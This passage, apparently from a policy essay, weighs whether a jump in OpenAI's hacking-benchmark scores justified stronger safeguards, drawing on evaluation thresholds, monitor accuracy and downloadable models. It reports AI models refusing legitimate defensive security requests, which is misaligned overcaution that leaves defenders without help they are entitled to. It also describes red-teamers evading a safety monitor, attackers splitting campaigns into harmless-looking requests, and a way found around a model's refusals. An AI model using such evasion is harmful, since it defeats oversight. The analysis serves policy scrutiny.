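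The faster estimate has some support from software engineering, where METR found that horizons double about every 4.2 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that UK AISI considers its own results consistent with that finding.

A large jump can therefore justify action even if the new model is clearly below the threshold, because the next one may not be. The appropriate action is to build and test safeguards for the next model, since restricting the current one does little about a danger it doesn't pose. OpenAI's December statement came eight weeks before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, so work on any safeguards that took months had to have started by about then.

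### The argument for acting on the jump alone

The argument that OpenAI should have applied stronger safeguards to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because of the jump needs five premises:

1. The rise was real, not the result of luck or a change in the puzzles.
2. It reflected what the model could do for an attacker.
3. Better puzzle-solving carries over to attacks that cause severe harm.
4. At the new score, OpenAI could no longer rule out danger.
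5. The safeguards would have prevented enough harm to justify their cost.

Luck can't plausibly explain a 49-point gain. A change in the puzzles is harder to rule out, because OpenAI didn't say which difficulty level the 27% referred to, but it's fairly certain that performance improved.

It is less clear how much of the rise would have helped an attacker. Gains from compaction would help, but gains from copied flags wouldn't, and nobody has published an audit of the solves. Irregular's tests showed no gain, though they made little use of compaction.

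CTF scores are linked even more weakly to severe harm, since no score marked the point at which a model could take over a simulated network. The Frontier Model Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. It suggests checking whether models can help plan attacks, find zero-days, write complex malware, gain privileges inside a system and attack hardened targets on their own. CTFs test only some of these abilities.

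According to OpenAI, the fourth premise was false because 76% was below its canary threshold. A critic could reply that the threshold is secret and may be too high, but would then need evidence about where OpenAI set the threshold as well as about the jump.

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face intrusion, but they are less reliable against people trying to get past them. In one exercise before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, outside testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful or high-risk content that the monitor failed to block and found 132 confirmed cases, about one every 16 hours. OpenAI also acknowledges that attackers might split a campaign into small requests that each look harmless, a risk it calls "under-studied".

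The full argument therefore fails, but the rise in scores still justified preparing safeguards and running harder tests. Those steps required only a small chance that one of OpenAI's next models would be dangerous, and a large, probably real rise was enough to establish that. OpenAI reached roughly this conclusion in December 2025.

### The burden on defenders

Safeguards can also harm defenders by blocking their work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to AI models while defending live systems in a national competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or watered-down answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3% for requests to analyse malware and 43.8% for requests to harden a system against attack.

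Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the mention from the first group cut refusals to 13.7%, so the difference wasn't just due to harder requests. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Recent cases suggest the problem persists. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines when commercial models refused to help analyse the July intrusion. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

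Governments can also overreact. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable write proofs of concept, small demonstrations that a vulnerability is real. Security teams often use these to understand and fix flaws. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision. One critic, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

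Any decision to strengthen safeguards should account for these burdens on defenders, which may be large enough to rule out some measures. They weigh most heavily against safeguards that react to the wording of a request, because a model can't check a claim of authorisation and attackers make the same claim. A company can verify a customer's identity, however, so vetted access should hinder defenders less than blanket refusals, as long as defenders arrange it before they are under attack.

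Monitoring has a similar problem, because most users are harmless. Suppose that in ordinary use only one cybersecurity prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that OpenAI's monitor catches 78% of these, as it did in a test on difficult prompts, but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. Only about 7% of flagged prompts would then be dangerous. A flag may therefore justify reviewing an account, but it is weak grounds for banning the user.

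### Companies' incentives

A company may benefit from sounding alarmed, since a warning that its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that had the opposite incentive, to hide problems. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. AI companies could be tempted to either overstate or understate risk, because a High classification is impressive but also expensive.

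Independent tests are the best check on the gains that developers report. UK AISI, which doesn't sell models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed, so the alarm in April 2026 wasn't just marketing. Irregular's results gave much less support to the jump OpenAI reported in 2025.

A company can also change the threshold at which it requires stronger safeguards. When OpenAI explained why GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need safeguards for use inside the company, it said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. The narrower reading, which also requires long-range autonomy, may well have been the original intention. But OpenAI announced it just as the broader reading would have become burdensome, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was clarifying its standard or weakening it.

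McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers set the scores that would rule a capability in or out before they run the test, and say whether they did so. A company could still change its rules for a good reason, such as a broken test, but the change would be visible. Vague definitions make it easier to shift a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many companies' thresholds depend on words like "significant" or "meaningful", and that there is little agreement on what counts as a well-protected target.

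### Models that anyone can download

Some people doubt that restrictions are worthwhile if a downloadable model will soon have the same abilities. UK AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

How soon trailing models catch up depends on which result they have to match. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after UK AISI reported the first completions by any model. But Kimi K3 averaged only step 17, while the best US models averaged 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI. It also gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-building tasks, whereas the best models did so in about 20.

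If rivals will soon catch up, a safeguard can prevent less harm, but it can also cost less. Suppose vetted access would cost £30 million over a year and avoid £200 million of harm. If an equally capable downloadable model appears after six months and the company then lifts the restriction, both amounts fall by about half, and the break-even probability stays at 15%. If the company keeps the restriction for the whole year, it pays the full cost for half the benefit, and the break-even probability rises to 30%. Rivals' progress is therefore a reason to review safeguards regularly rather than go without them. Defenders can also use the stronger model to find and fix flaws in the months before the downloadable one appears.

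Developers of downloadable models can also take precautions. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The odds of success fell by more than half, but the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

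Nobody can withdraw a downloadable model once people have copied it, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Its developer therefore needs a stronger case that the model isn't dangerous than a company that can still restrict or withdraw its model after release.

### A checklist for a published jump

McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard has 28 criteria. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but expect it to be fairly easy to extend to hacking. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the standard and found that all of them were weak at providing sample test material and detailed elicitation conditions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of more general US government guidance in January 2026 and said consistent practices "are only beginning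 to emerge".

The checklist below adapts these ideas to a jump in hacking scores. OpenAI gets credit for information in its system cards, although McCaslin and colleagues would want everything in one document.

| What a published jump should come with | OpenAI's report of 27% to 76% |
|---|---|
| Confirmation that both models faced the same challenges, and how many | Missing |
| The number of attempts and the scoring rule | In the system cards |
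| The success rate of a single attempt | Missing for the CTFs |
| Margins of error | Missing |
| The harness, token budget, turn limit and web access for each model | Partial: the November card mentions compaction and up to ten context windows |
| Results for both models under both sets of conditions | Missing |
| An audit of how the models got the flags | None mentioned |
| Human results on the same challenges | Missing: an expert judged the difficulty |
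| Results from other tests, including outside ones that disagree | In the November card |
| The scores that would rule danger in or out, set in advance | Missing: OpenAI said only that the result was below its threshold |
| What the company expects next and what it will do | Partial: OpenAI described its plans but gave no probability or date |

A short report can cover much of this. UK AISI and CAISI's brief assessment of Kimi K3 gives the number of exploit tasks, 95% confidence intervals, the number of attempts on the network test and the token limit. It also names the models that had their safeguards switched off and lists ways the test network was easier than a real one.

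The threshold is the most important thing missing from OpenAI's report for judging whether the jump called for stronger safeguards. A score of 76% would be a reason to hurry if the threshold were 78%, but would leave more time if it were 95%. If OpenAI thinks publishing the threshold would be risky, it could show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement, as McCaslin and colleagues advise for sensitive details.
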